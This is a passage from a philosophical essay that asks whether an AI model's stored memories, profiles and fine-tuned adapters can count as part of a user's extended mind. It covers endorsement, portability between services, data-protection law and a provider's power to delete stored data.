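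Dash and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o model label the entries by content, and it labelled 52 per cent of them as containing psychological content, such as a desire, an intention or an emotion. One example is an entry about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions, which is close to the line in Ruth's profile. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels for the psychological categories matched the model's 93 per cent of the time on average. This is slightly weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems, because several of the categories are rare, and a labeller who always answered "no" to a rare category would usually be right. The labels matched only 74 per cent of the time on whether an entry contained personal data in the legal sense, so the estimate that 28 per cent of entries did is less reliable.

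Zaman and Hoque, who were mainly interested in health, argue that ChatGPT turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. In one of their examples, an entry records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and a low evening fever. But they don't report how often this happened. They had a model replace the personal details in their examples with invented ones, and they list messages and memory entries in separate tables, so readers can't compare an entry with the message behind it.

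Their counts give the claim little support. Symptoms made up 16 per cent of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4 per cent of those in memory, and high-risk material made up about 3.6 per cent of both. The labels are also inconsistent. The model classed 41 per cent of memory entries as health disclosures, yet it gave 82 per cent of all entries the lowest risk score, which was meant for text without personal health data. ChatGPT may well turn symptoms into traits, but the audit doesn't establish how often.

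Both audits cover only the older list of saved memories. Zaman and Hoque's data end in February 2026, before OpenAI released the current version of Dreaming, its background process for compiling memory, on 4 June (*ChatGPT Memory Upgrade*, 2026). An earlier version was already working alongside the list for paying users, but neither audit examined what it produced. As OpenAI describes it, Dreaming doesn't rely on requests, so the share of memories that users didn't request is probably higher now. Zaman and Hoque believe the data users can export from ChatGPT no longer includes their memory entries, which may make this hard for outsiders to check.

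### Requested, accurate and endorsed

Neither audit measured endorsement. Suppose Ruth mentions while planning a trip that she can't drive, and the software saves "User doesn't drive" without being asked. She sincerely told the assistant this, and the entry exists because she did, so it arguably meets both parts of the condition. The 96 per cent of entries that users didn't request therefore can't all be assumed to be entries they never endorsed.

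How closely the entries follow the users' own words is a better guide. Dash and colleagues report that 84 per cent of memories are directly grounded in what they call user context. The figure measures word overlap, the fraction of the words in an entry that also appear in some earlier text. It was 47 per cent when they compared the entry only with the message that triggered it, 63 per cent with all the user's messages so far in that conversation, and 84 per cent only when they also included earlier memories, most of which the software itself had written. An entry can therefore score well by repeating an earlier one, and common words will turn up somewhere in any long history.

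Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the entries, again with the full history. It rated 77 per cent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. The researchers agreed with about 94 per cent of the 50 ratings they checked. Some entries may have scored badly because they came from uploaded files, which GPT-4o didn't have. If a sincere statement in a chat counts as endorsement, at most about 77 per cent of the entries pass.

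The true share is probably lower, because people type many things they don't believe. They draft speeches for other people, paste in articles and invent characters. One user in the audit asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, apparently a fictional character, and ChatGPT saved the new occupation as a memory. The request came from the user, but the saved entry didn't record anything the user believed.

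An entry can also be accurate without the user having endorsed it. After a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". This is probably true, and the user would probably agree if asked. It is less clear that Ruth would agree with "Doubts her career choices". The entry may be a fair conclusion from months of her complaints about work, and a perceptive friend might have reached it too. But Ruth may never have drawn that conclusion herself, and she might reject it on reading it.

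Changes in wording matter for the same reason. If Ruth writes in January that she has a cough, she endorses a claim about that week. An undated entry that reads "Ruth has a cough" is a different claim, and by March it is false. She didn't endorse that claim, although nearly every word in the entry is hers.

Endorsing a fact is also different from wanting an assistant to keep it. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. They explain that a user may be happy for an assistant to remember that she works in technology, but not that she is looking for another job while still employed. She believes both facts and supplied both herself, so the entry about the job search could meet the fourth condition, past endorsement, even though she wants it gone. That condition concerns what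 she believes and gives her no say over what a company stores. The entry would probably fail the condition about use, since people seldom rely on an entry they wish didn't exist.

### Memories that nobody decides to form

People also form most of their memories without deciding to. Inga didn't choose to store the museum's address, and nobody could get through a day if they had to approve each memory first. A defender of the extended mind can reply that it's unfair to hold software to a higher standard.

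This shows that a request isn't necessary, but the fourth condition requires endorsement, not a request, and Inga presumably accepted the address when she learned it. The reply is more convincing for beliefs that people have never consciously considered. After a few visits, Inga might believe that the café near the museum is overpriced without ever putting the thought into words. If her brain can form a belief this way, the parity principle suggests that something outside her head could hold such a belief too. Clark and Chalmers had related cases in mind when they called the condition arguable.

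A critic can answer that Inga's brain formed the belief from her own experience and for her own use, whereas another party's software selected Ruth's entries for purposes that were not hers. The first audit gives this some support, since 73 per cent of the psychological entries recorded desires and only 14 per cent emotions. Dash and colleagues suggest that users' lasting goals are more useful to a conversational product than their passing moods. If that is right, the software selects what is useful for answering, which may not be what Ruth would most like to remember.

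But the purpose of the selection doesn't determine whose belief it is. Ruth presumably wants useful answers too, so her purposes and the provider's often coincide. A school chooses which capital cities a child must learn for its own reasons, and the child still ends up with beliefs of her own, because she hears that Lima is the capital of Peru, accepts it and can use it afterwards. The software compiled the line about Ruth's career from her chats and put it in her profile, but the line never reached her. That is why the critic is right about this line, and it would be just as good a reason if a charity ran the software.

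Dropping the fourth condition wouldn't make the line about her career one of Ruth's beliefs, because she doesn't consult or trust a sentence she doesn't know about. The condition matters for entries she uses but has never endorsed. Suppose she complained in March that a supplier's deliveries were late and mentioned his prices once, and the software recorded that she had rejected him over price. In September she asks why she rejected him, reads "price" and accepts it automatically, as she does everything in her notes. Did she already believe in August that price was the reason?

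With the fourth condition, Ruth acquired the belief only when she read the answer. Without it, she may have believed it since March, as people hold false memories they haven't recalled for months. The second answer isn't absurd, but it counts a sentence as Ruth's belief when she would merely accept it if she saw it, which is how the problem with Laura and Wikipedia began. A defender who drops the uptake requirement to let in software-written entries also loses one of the main reasons for excluding the base model, and has to argue instead that the model's weights contain no definite statement until someone asks.

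### Approving an entry afterwards

Suppose Otto's sister writes an address in his notebook while he is asleep. He reads it the next morning, agrees with it and leaves it there. From then on, it seems as much his as the entries he wrote himself. Strictly speaking, it fails the second part of the condition, because his sister put it in the notebook before he had endorsed it. But it is still there because he agrees with it; otherwise he would have crossed it out. Since Clark and Chalmers were willing to consider dropping the historical element altogether, a later endorsement should be enough.

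Reviewing a memory page could do the same for software-written entries, but Ruth would have to see the actual statement, consider whether it is true and be able to remove it. The 65 users in the first audit had an average of about 32 entries each, and someone who quickly scrolls through that many to find one embarrassing item to delete hasn't endorsed the rest. Ruth also can't endorse a statement that ChatGPT's memory summary omits.

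Leaving an entry alone can suggest that the user endorses it only if the user knows it is there. Many people have a poor understanding of what an assistant remembers. In the interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, a substantial group of the 18 participants thought that memory lasted only within a single conversation, and one participant was unsure whether the feature existed. Users also can't rely on an alert. When Zaman and Hoque tested ChatGPT themselves, it didn't show the "memory updated" notice every time it saved something.

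No study seems to have established how often users review what an assistant has stored. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, a study of how personalization changes a model's answers. They guided the users to the list of saved memories and asked whether they had known about the feature and planned to remove anything, but the paper doesn't report the replies.

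The other evidence comes from small or selected groups. Xu and colleagues surveyed people who had wanted an AI to forget something. Some realized only afterwards that the assistant had kept what they told it. Others struggled to search long memory lists or find the controls, and some did nothing because they didn't know what would work. Because of how the group was selected, the survey can't show how common these problems are, but it does suggest that reviewing memories is difficult even for people with a strong reason to do it. Some users manage it, though. Two people interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on AI companions, discussed inspecting, changing or deleting stored memories.

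Without a reliable estimate of how many users review the memory entries that software writes about them, we can't assume that a typical user has endorsed hers this way. It is easier for a user to judge her own assistant, because she knows whether she has ever opened the page that lists the entries.

She may also review an entry when a reply uses it. ChatGPT's list of the sources behind a reply can help, because users can edit or delete what they find there, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Even without that list, a reply that begins "Since you don't drive" shows Ruth the entry, and if she reads it and agrees, she has endorsed it. Most later endorsement probably happens this way, if it happens at all. She can't endorse an entry this way if it influences a reply without appearing in it.

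Some designers would rather have users decide before anything is saved. Xu and colleagues built FENCE, which lets users choose from 15 kinds of information, such as health, career-sensitive facts and negative self-image. It then keeps any conversation that touches on a chosen subject out of memory. In a trial with 15 people, participants reported understanding better what the system would remember, but the sessions lasted about an hour and tested only first impressions.

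A rule of this kind might have kept the line about Ruth's career out of her profile. But having the rule wouldn't mean that she endorses what remains, because it sorts conversations by subject, regardless of whether the software records what she said or what it inferred. She could allow the software to remember things about her work and still disagree with some of what it writes about it.

### Ruth's instruction, saved memory and profile

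Ruth's custom instruction passes the test most clearly, but it expresses a wish about how the assistant should behave. Endorsing it makes the wish hers without giving her a belief about the world. A custom instruction that stated a fact, such as "My team has nine people", would be a better candidate for an extended belief. She would have written it herself and could look it up when booking a table.

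The walnut entry passes too, since she asked for it. She should still check the wording, because a user who asks for a memory doesn't necessarily write it. If the software had saved "allergic to nuts", the entry would be broader than what she said, and she might turn down an almond cake she could safely eat.

The entry "Doubts her career choices" fails because Ruth has never read it. Her own complaints prompted it, but that doesn't make the conclusion hers. If she read it and agreed, it would pass from then on. If she instead replaced it with "wants to move into training within two years", the entry would be her own statement, like the custom instruction.

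Ruth's stored chats meet the endorsement test better than the profile that the software compiled from them. When she wrote in March that the supplier's deliveries were late, she meant it, and the chat preserves her sentence with its date and context. She may not endorse the assistant's replies, because she may have skimmed them or disagreed without replying. So the notes on the supplier, which also did well on use and access, pass the endorsement test when the system retrieves her own words, but a later summary of those words has to be checked separately.

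### An adapter has nothing to read

The adapter trained on Ruth's sent emails contains no statements for her to approve. Its millions of numbers jointly affect every reply, so she can't remove one habit and keep the others.

Ruth wrote the emails and presumably stood by each one when she sent it. But training can pick up patterns that appear only across many emails. Suppose she apologizes more to senior colleagues than to anyone else and has never noticed. The adapter could reproduce this habit in every draft to her director, though she endorsed only the individual apologies.

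So Ruth can endorse only the adapter's effects. She can read a draft and send it if it sounds right. She could also have the assistant write a dozen typical emails with the adapter and a dozen without, and decide which she prefers. This would be good evidence that the adapter suits her, but each approval covers only the draft she has read, and the next request may reveal an effect she hasn't seen. She could review a full list of 32 memories in a few minutes, but she can only sample what an adapter does.

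A defender may point out that skills are opaque in the same way. A pianist judges her touch by the sound and has never inspected or endorsed the nerve connections that produce it, but her playing is still her own. This is a good reply, but the fourth condition applies only to beliefs. So even if the adapter is part of Ruth's writing skill, her approval of the drafts doesn't show that it holds any of her beliefs.

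Facts pose a harder problem. If several of the emails mention the supplier's late deliveries, the adapter may lead the model to repeat the complaint. Ruth could ask about the supplier and approve the answer, but she wouldn't know what else the adapter had absorbed or which questions would reveal it.

Storing facts in weights doesn't have to create this problem. In Li's Engram experiments, the system wrote each fact into the memory table separately, so a provider could keep a readable list of the facts beside the numbers. Ruth could then check the list, though she would have to trust the system to reproduce the sentences faithfully. With an adapter trained on whole emails, nobody wrote down the separate facts, so the provider has no list to show her.

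## Moving the user-specific part to another model

Otto can take his notebook to the museum or the doctor's, so its entries are there when he needs them. Anyone who reads English could also read "53rd Street" to him if he lost his glasses. Ruth can likewise open her assistant on any phone and have her records with her, but it is harder for her to move them to a rival service, where a different base model would use them.

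Clark and Chalmers discuss only whether a resource travels with the person. They consider the objection that real cognition is a package of resources a person can bring to any task anywhere, and that notebooks and screens are too easily separated from her. They reply, in line with their condition on access, that the resource only has to be generally there when she needs it. This doesn't require the resource to work with a second reader as well.

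The claim about Ruth includes her records in her mind but not the base model, so it matters whether the records work with a different model. Ruth can test this by moving them to a rival service, whereas switching them off for one chat shows only that the model can work without them. If a different model gives her the same answer from the notes on the supplier she rejected in March, the information in those notes wasn't stored in the first model's weights or written in a code that only that model could use.

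The same words can still have different effects in different models. "Keep answers short" might get three sentences from one model and three paragraphs from another. "Doubts her career choices" might make one assistant encouraging about a job offer and another cautious. If a belief is whatever plays the right role in guiding someone, moving an entry to another model can change its role even when every word is preserved. The risk is small for the notes on the supplier, because Ruth reads the answer and interprets it herself, but larger for entries that affect her only through a model's advice.

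### Ruth changes assistants

If Ruth decides to leave ChatGPT in late 2026, she can download her chats as an archive, or ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her and then give its answer to the new assistant.

To get the archive, she requests an export in ChatGPT's settings and receives a ZIP file. She has to upload it to Gemini herself because the two services don't connect directly. Gemini accepts files of up to 5 gigabytes, according to Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature*. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reported that Google and Meta let users import chat files from other services, while Claude accepts a summary of memory instead.

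To get the summary, Ruth pastes the prompt from Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* into ChatGPT. With it, she asks ChatGPT to list every stored memory and anything else it has learned about her, including her instructions, personal details, projects, tools and preferences, in her own words where possible and with dates if available. She also asks it not to summarise, group or omit anything, and then to confirm whether the list is complete. She copies the answer into Claude's import page. Claude extracts what it treats as key information and stores it as separate entries, which she can review. Gemini's import feature also uses a prepared prompt and a pasted answer.

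Shanklin (2026) promises more in the headline *Here's How To Switch From ChatGPT To Claude Without Losing Any Information* than Anthropic does. Anthropic calls memory imports experimental and warns that Claude may not always incorporate them. It also says that Claude's memory focuses on work, so it may not keep unrelated personal details. Ruth's notes on the supplier have a good chance of surviving, but her walnut allergy may not, because it is a personal detail and Claude doesn't save health information by default. She would have to check that entry and perhaps add it again.

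Her four items, and the stored chats, move in different ways:

| Item | How Ruth can move it | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instruction | Copy the sentence from the settings | How the new model follows it |
| Saved memory | Copy the entry, or ask the old assistant to list it | Its wording and date, and whether the new service keeps it |
| Synthesised profile | Ask the old assistant to describe it | Details may disappear, change or be invented |
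| Stored chats | Download the archive, if the new service accepts it | Which passages the new software finds |
| Adapter | Train a new one on the same emails | All the trained numbers |

### Why a description is not a copy

A copied file contains the same characters as the original, and software can verify this. But when Ruth asks ChatGPT what it remembers, the model writes new text from what the provider's software has put in its input. If retrieval doesn't fetch the old chat about the colleague who avoids eggs, the model can't list it. It may also merge two entries or state a guess as a fact. Asking it to confirm that the list is complete doesn't solve the problem, because the model generates the confirmation too and can't check for entries that aren't in its input.

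The description can also lose information about where an entry came from. In the old account, an entry might have a date, a link to a chat and an indication of whether Ruth asked for it. In the pasted list, "is allergic to walnuts" and "doubts her career choices" may be two similar lines without those details. The new software then makes its own entries from this list, so the new model selects from what the old one had already selected.

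Copying the text from the settings avoids the first of these steps. Anthropic says its settings page shows the memory exactly as Claude receives it, so a user leaving Claude can take the actual entries. ChatGPT's memory summary is less useful because OpenAI says it may omit details. ChatGPT's official export may not help either. MemoryPlugin, which sells a memory service shared between assistants, says the export contains conversations but no saved memory entries. The company benefits from saying so, but Zaman and Hoque also suspected that exports no longer include these entries.

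The description does have an unexpected advantage, since it may be where Ruth first sees the line about her career. She can then delete the line before importing the rest, or keep it because she agrees with it. If she keeps it, there is a better case for calling the imported entry hers than there was for the original.

She could also let the new assistant work out a fresh profile from her old chats. Language models make this much easier than it used to be. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) points out that services may no longer need to agree on a format if the importing software can interpret data in any form. But the new model may interpret her chats differently from the old one.

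In TechRadar's *I tried Proton's AI Paper Trail tool*, a reporter uploaded a ChatGPT archive to a free tool from the privacy company Proton, whose language model, Lumo, compiled a profile from it. The profile tracked health changes over several months and included financial details that the reporter had never explicitly mentioned. The section on family was fabricated. This was one person's trial of a tool that shows people how much they have disclosed, so it can't show how often an import would go wrong, but it does show that a profile built from real conversations can contain things nobody said. If Ruth's new assistant builds a profile this way, she will need to check it as carefully as she would have had to check the old one.

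### Choosing what to take

An archive can also contain too much. Ruth may want her new assistant to have the notes on the supplier but not her evening complaints about her director. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights advocacy group, built a tool called Selective Memory for this purpose. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, the tool reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file and uses keywords and simple patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, finances or location. The user then chooses which conversations to keep and what to remove from them, and downloads the cleaned file. The tool runs entirely on the user's device.

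The Center calls the tool a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act. Users currently have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time, which few people with a year of chats will do. Keywords are also limited, since a rule for medical terms would match "allergic" but could easily miss "I lie awake every Sunday".

Ruth's choices with such a tool would be better evidence of endorsement than her leaving old records untouched. They would still be weak evidence, because she could want an assistant to have the record of a conversation without believing its contents.

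### Keeping the memory outside every assistant

Ruth could also keep the records in a single store and give different models access to it. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes this design. Each entry would be readable text with a date, a source, a category and a level of confidence. Assistants would request information from the store through a common interface. Software between the assistants and the store would check what Ruth had permitted and pass on only what the task required, and a log would record which assistant had read or changed which entry.

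The proposal also requires that what the user has declared be kept strictly separate from what a model has inferred, and that the inferences be visible and open to correction. Ruth's walnut entry and the line about her career would then have different labels in any model they were moved to. A pasted list tends to lose these labels, which Ruth would need to tell which entries she has endorsed.

Data in a common format would still need to be interpreted. In one of the report's examples, a pupil named Alice switches from one mathematics program to another and takes her profile with her. The profile lists mastery scores of 0.92 for linear equations and 0.48 for word problems. The new program has to map these scores onto its own curriculum, because 0.48 on one program's word problems may not mean the same as 0.48 on another's. A record of a walnut allergy is easier to move because English speakers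 already agree on what the words mean.

This arrangement for moving between models is the closest to Otto's notebook. Ruth would have a lasting record, and whichever model she was using would give her information from it. But software would still determine which entries each model received, so she would need a way to look up the rest herself.

Nobody has built this at scale. Stanford HAI acknowledges that earlier personal data stores failed to spread, partly because people had to host them, and that the companies best placed to build rich memories gain most from keeping them where they are. There are narrower proposals for common formats. Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* describes one for conversation histories, covering messages, context and metadata. In *Memory Belongs to the User*, Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026) propose one for memory itself, in which exports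 are plain files that the user holds, and software that receives them must preserve any field it doesn't recognize unchanged. They write that users currently have no way to move an assistant's memory. That is too strong now that Claude and Gemini import it, but fair if it means that users can't move the memory intact.

### What the law lets Ruth take

Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to data portability. If Ruth is in the EU, she can demand the personal data she has provided to a company in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. She can also have the first company send it directly to the second where technically feasible. The right applies to automated processing based on her consent or a contract with her.

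The word "provided" causes most of the difficulty. Data protection authorities read it to include what a user types in and what a company observes about her activity, such as her search history, but not what the company infers from either. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), an anonymous blog article, applies this reading to AI services and concludes that much of what an assistant infers or generates falls outside the right.

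Ruth's custom instruction and her own messages are clearly within it. "Doubts her career choices" is probably outside, because the software inferred it. Her walnut entry is in between, because she provided the fact, but the provider could argue that the stored sentence is its own rewording and that she already has the fact in her chat archive. This could affect a large share of saved memories, since Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote most of them without the user asking.

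The right of access in Article 15 is broader because it covers personal data in general, including inferences. The participants in that audit used it to obtain their data. Ruth may therefore have a right to read the line about her career but not to receive it in a form that another assistant can use.

The legal boundary is similar to the one between entries Ruth has endorsed and entries she hasn't, but not identical. A log of when she uses the assistant counts as provided, though she has never endorsed it. If she reads an inferred entry and silently agrees with it, the entry becomes a better candidate for being one of her beliefs, but its legal status doesn't change. If she replaces the entry with "wants to move into training within two years", she has arguably provided the new sentence and can take it with her.

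The right to a direct transfer has had little effect in practice. In *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), the Data Transfer Initiative reports that, with few exceptions, direct transfers are still a work in progress, and doubts that technical feasibility can still be the obstacle. In *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (2026), Borem and Dusseault name usability, incompatible systems and a lack of trust between services as the main barriers.

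Newer rules could apply to assistants more directly. The EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes stronger portability duties on the very large platforms that the European Commission designates. According to the Data Transfer Initiative, the Open Markets Institute and others have asked the Commission to designate virtual assistants and chatbots. In the United States, Utah's Digital Choice Act creates portability duties for social media services, and legislators elsewhere have drafted similar laws that include AI.

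California Legislature's *AB 2169* (2026), one of these bills, would apply to companies that deploy AI models as well as to social media companies. According to an automated summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, users could request their "contextual data", including data generated from their interactions with a model. That wording could cover the line about Ruth's career. Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability* (2026), as introduced, defines the same term to include prompts, conversation histories, files and preferences, but it doesn't expressly mention inferences. Both bills exclude trade secrets, which might let a company withhold part of a profile by arguing that it would reveal how the software works. Both show what a law could cover, but Ruth can't rely on them in late 2026.

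One California law, enacted in September 2026, does deal with assistants' memory, but it limits that memory instead of making it portable. The law requires companion chatbots to have persistent memory switched off by default for children, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

None of these rules would give Ruth the base model, and advocates of portability don't ask for it. In 2025 the Data Transfer Initiative proposed that users should be able to move personal data, including data that customises a service, but not model weights or training data. This is almost the same division as in the claim about Ruth's mind, but the reasons are different. A company can't reasonably hand its model to every departing customer, whether or not the model was part of anyone's thinking.

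### Why adapters move badly

The adapter trained on Ruth's emails is hers in the sense that nobody else uses it, but she would gain little by downloading it to use with another model. An adapter is a set of corrections to particular weights. If the new model's matrices have a different shape, the software can't add the corrections. Even if the shapes match, the result is likely to be useless, because two models trained separately don't use the same internal directions for the same features of a text. A correction that shortened Ruth's sentences in one model might do something unrelated in another.

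Even an update from the same company can break an adapter. Apple lets developers train adapters for the language model built into its devices. According to its documentation, each adapter is compatible with only one version of that model, so developers must train a new one for every new version. An adapter may still work after an update that changes few of the weights, but its owner can't count on that.

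Researchers have found ways to reproduce an adapter's effects in another model. *Trans-LoRA* (2024) describes one that doesn't need the original training data. The old model, with its adapter, answers many artificial examples, and the developers train a new adapter so that the new model gives similar answers. The researchers tried this within and between two families of open models, Llama and Gemma, and report that the new adapters mostly did as well as the old ones or better. They tested skills such as reasoning and programming. Imitating one woman's emails is a different task and is harder to score.

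Although this method is called transfer, none of the old adapter's numbers end up in the new one. The new model learns from examples of what the old one did. Ruth can get the same result more simply by training a new adapter on her sent emails, which she still has, provided that the new service allows it. She can carry only the training material from model to model. Li's Engram design has a similar limitation, because the values in a user's rows work only in the network that produced them. A provider that kept a readable list of the facts could write them into another network.

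So the adapter is easy to separate from the base model but hard to move to another, because it does almost nothing outside the original. If the claim requires a unit that works with more than one model, Ruth's saved memories qualify but her adapter doesn't.

### A test of what survives

Ruth can measure roughly how much of her memory survives a move. Before she exports anything, she writes 40 questions whose answers depend on her history, together with the correct answers. One asks why she rejected the supplier, and another asks who on her team avoids eggs. She puts them to the old assistant with its memory on and then off. She does the same with the new assistant after the import. Suppose these invented scores are the result:

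| | With memory | Without memory | Memory's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 34 | 10 | 24 |
| New model | 28 | 12 | 16 |

The share of the memory's contribution that survives is

(28 − 12) / (34 − 10) = 16 / 24, or about 67 per cent.

The scores without memory matter because a model can guess some answers. For instance, late delivery is a common reason to reject a supplier. If Ruth compared only 28 with 34, she would conclude that 82 per cent had survived and credit the import with answers the new model could have guessed.

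She can't tell from the result why the rest was lost. The import may have dropped entries, or the new model may be worse at using them. To help separate these causes, she could put the imported entries into a fresh account with the old service and ask the same questions. If the old model scored 31, the imported text would preserve (31 − 10) / 24, or about 88 per cent, of the original contribution. Most of the loss would then come from how the new model used the text.

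Forty questions are also too few for a precise estimate. A rough calculation that treats the four scores as independent gives a 95 per cent range of about 28 to 105 per cent. The true uncertainty may be smaller because the same questions appear in every run, but the difference between a score of 67 and one of 75 still isn't a good reason for Ruth to choose one service over another.

The percentage also gives every question the same weight. Losing her preference for grams and losing her reason for rejecting a supplier each count as one wrong answer, although only the second might cost her company money. She should read the wrong answers as well as count them, because an invented reason for rejecting the supplier may mislead her, whereas she can look up the reason if the assistant answers "I don't know."

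The claim that the records are a separate unit requires them to work with another model. Even a perfect score would show only that they do. Whether Ruth believes what they contain would still depend on how she uses them.

### When the model changes and the memories stay

Most users never move to a rival provider, but nearly all have their model replaced by a newer one. The user's memories usually stay in her account, and the new model receives them. This is the reverse of Ruth's move, since the service stays the same and keeps the user's records.

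In the best-known case, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Users complained that GPT-5 was colder and less engaging, even though they still had their custom instructions, saved memories and chats. So many objected that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It finally withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some people depended on the model in their work, and others were attached to it as a companion. The loss of choice also helped turn private complaints into a campaign.

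If the memories stayed and the users still felt a loss, much of what they missed was presumably in the shared part. GPT-4o's warmth came from its weights and perhaps from the provider's instructions, both broadly the same for everyone. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the new model may have made less use of the same memories, so that people missed the combination of the old model and their memories. Users had also learned how to get good results from the old model and had to start again with the new one. People who post in a protest are also not typical of all users. No study seems to have changed the model and the memories separately, without telling people which had changed, to see which loss they notice more.

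Missing something doesn't make it part of oneself, so this doesn't show that the shared model is part of the user's mind. People who had lost an AI companion described losing someone else, which suggests that they didn't regard the model as part of their own thinking. A widower may find that he can no longer plan a holiday or finish a crossword, but it doesn't follow that his wife was part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers would allow that a spouse could be in some cases.

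Users who had lost a way of working are harder for the defender to answer. If Ruth had drafted difficult letters with GPT-4o every week, the change could have disrupted an activity in which the model did much of the processing. All her facts would still be there, but the exchange that turned them into a letter would be different. This is consistent with the narrower version of the claim, which covers only standing beliefs, but it doesn't support a version that leaves the model out altogether.

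### Memories that cannot move

Nobody can transfer Inga's memory of the museum's address to another brain. As far as anyone knows, the memory consists of changes in the connections among her nerve cells, and the same changes in someone else's brain wouldn't mean "53rd Street". It is still her memory, so something doesn't have to be portable to be part of a mind.

The comparison with Inga's memory even favours the wrong part of Ruth's assistant. Her adapter resembles it more closely than her saved memories do, because training has fitted the adapter to one network and it is useless elsewhere. Someone who thinks external parts of the mind should work like biological memory might rank the adapter first. The saved memories move easily because they are ordinary sentences, so they could inform anyone. If Ruth gives her notes on the supplier to a colleague, he can import them into his own assistant.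 He then has the information, and he forms his own beliefs once he reads and accepts it, but he doesn't acquire Ruth's.

Copying also creates a difficulty that Inga doesn't have. Suppose Ruth imports her notes into Claude but keeps her ChatGPT account. In October she tells Claude that the supplier now delivers on time, but he is still listed as unreliable in the old account. If she consults both and trusts both, she may have inconsistent beliefs, as people often do. If she stops opening the old account, its copy fails the condition on use, and there is little reason to think it still holds her beliefs.

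Portability therefore gives the claim about Ruth limited support. It is good evidence that her records are distinct from a particular base model, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for those records to be part of her mind.

Whether the user-specific part can move to another model does matter a great deal for steady access over the years. Inga's memory doesn't need to survive a change of brain, because her brain lasts as long as she does. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for less than two years. If Ruth's notes had worked only with that model, she would have lost them when it was withdrawn, however much she relied on them.

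## When the provider deletes the memory or keeps it

Ruth's notes on the supplier can outlast a particular base model, but they are stored on a provider's servers. The provider can erase them without asking her. Otto could lose his notebook, but no company can erase it remotely. The provider can also keep Ruth's notes after she has tried to delete them.

The provider's power to delete Ruth's record suggests an argument against the claim that the record is part of her mind. A resource can be part of a mind only if it is reliably available, and nothing is reliably available if someone else may delete it tomorrow. So no record on a provider's servers can be part of her mind, however much she uses it.

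### Being available and being secure

The argument confuses reliability with security. A resource is reliable in practice if it is available nearly every time its user needs it. It is secure if it would survive misfortunes such as a fire, a bankruptcy or a change of policy. If a man leaves his notebook on a café table every lunchtime for ten years and always finds it again, the notebook is reliable but not secure. A diary in a vault that opens twice a year is secure, but its owner can rarely use it.

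Suppose Ruth asks about her notes 400 times in a year and gets an answer 398 times, or 99.5 per cent of the time. Suppose too that the provider has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing or deleting all of them. The notes then have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of surviving ten years. So notes that are available 99.5 per cent of the time can still have a risk of permanent loss that few people would accept for their family photographs.

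The condition on access requires a resource to be reliably available in practice. Clark and Chalmers say the risk of loss or damage doesn't disqualify an external resource, because the brain faces similar risks. Even if a stroke destroys Inga's memory of the museum's address tonight, she still believes this afternoon that it is on 53rd Street.

A provider's power to delete a memory doesn't show that the memory isn't part of the user's mind. A critic may answer that a provider decides what to delete, whereas a stroke is an accident. But suppose a dictator's surgeon could erase a prisoner's memories at any moment and never did. Her position would be intolerable because she would keep her memories only as long as the surgeon allowed, but they would still be part of her mind.

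Insecurity can still undermine the conditions indirectly. If Ruth has lost entries twice, she may start keeping her own list and checking the assistant against it, and so no longer rely on the assistant in the required way. Frequent losses would also lower the 99.5 per cent. A short interruption matters less. In *"The Extended Mind"—Extended*, Fulda recalls that four days without Internet access felt like losing a part of his mind, but even if he did lose it, he regained it when his access returned.

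### Clowes and Oliveira on control

Some philosophers think a resource must be under the user's control to some degree, as well as available, to count as part of the user's mind. In *Thinking in the Cloud*, Clowes (2014) argues that smartphones and online services meet most of the original four conditions too easily. He adds Sterelny's requirement that person and tool have adapted to each other, and his own requirement of "epistemic possession", which means the user must be able, at least minimally, to examine, police and revise what the resource contains. Clowes would therefore treat an online map that strangers can edit as part of the user's environment, even if the user consults it every day through his own customised screen.

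Claude's topic files do fairly well on this test, since Ruth can read, edit and delete them. ChatGPT's memory summary passes only for the details it shows. Policing is harder with either, because neither shows what has been removed, and Ruth might not notice if one of 32 entries disappeared. A history of changes, like the one Google is adding to Gemini, would help if it also recorded deletions she hadn't made.

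A person can have epistemic possession of a store that someone else could delete, judging by one of the two cases Clowes finds most convincing. Deacon Patrick Jones has had severe difficulty forming new memories since a brain injury. He keeps notes in Evernote, an online service, and searches them many times a day. When the psychologist Gary Marcus emailed him about an interview, Jones didn't know who Marcus was until he found a note identifying him and listing their earlier exchanges. Clowes counts Jones and his notes as one cognitive system, although the company behind Evernote could close his account. But he warns that companies' interests are likely to differ from their users', which may limit how far users should trust such systems.

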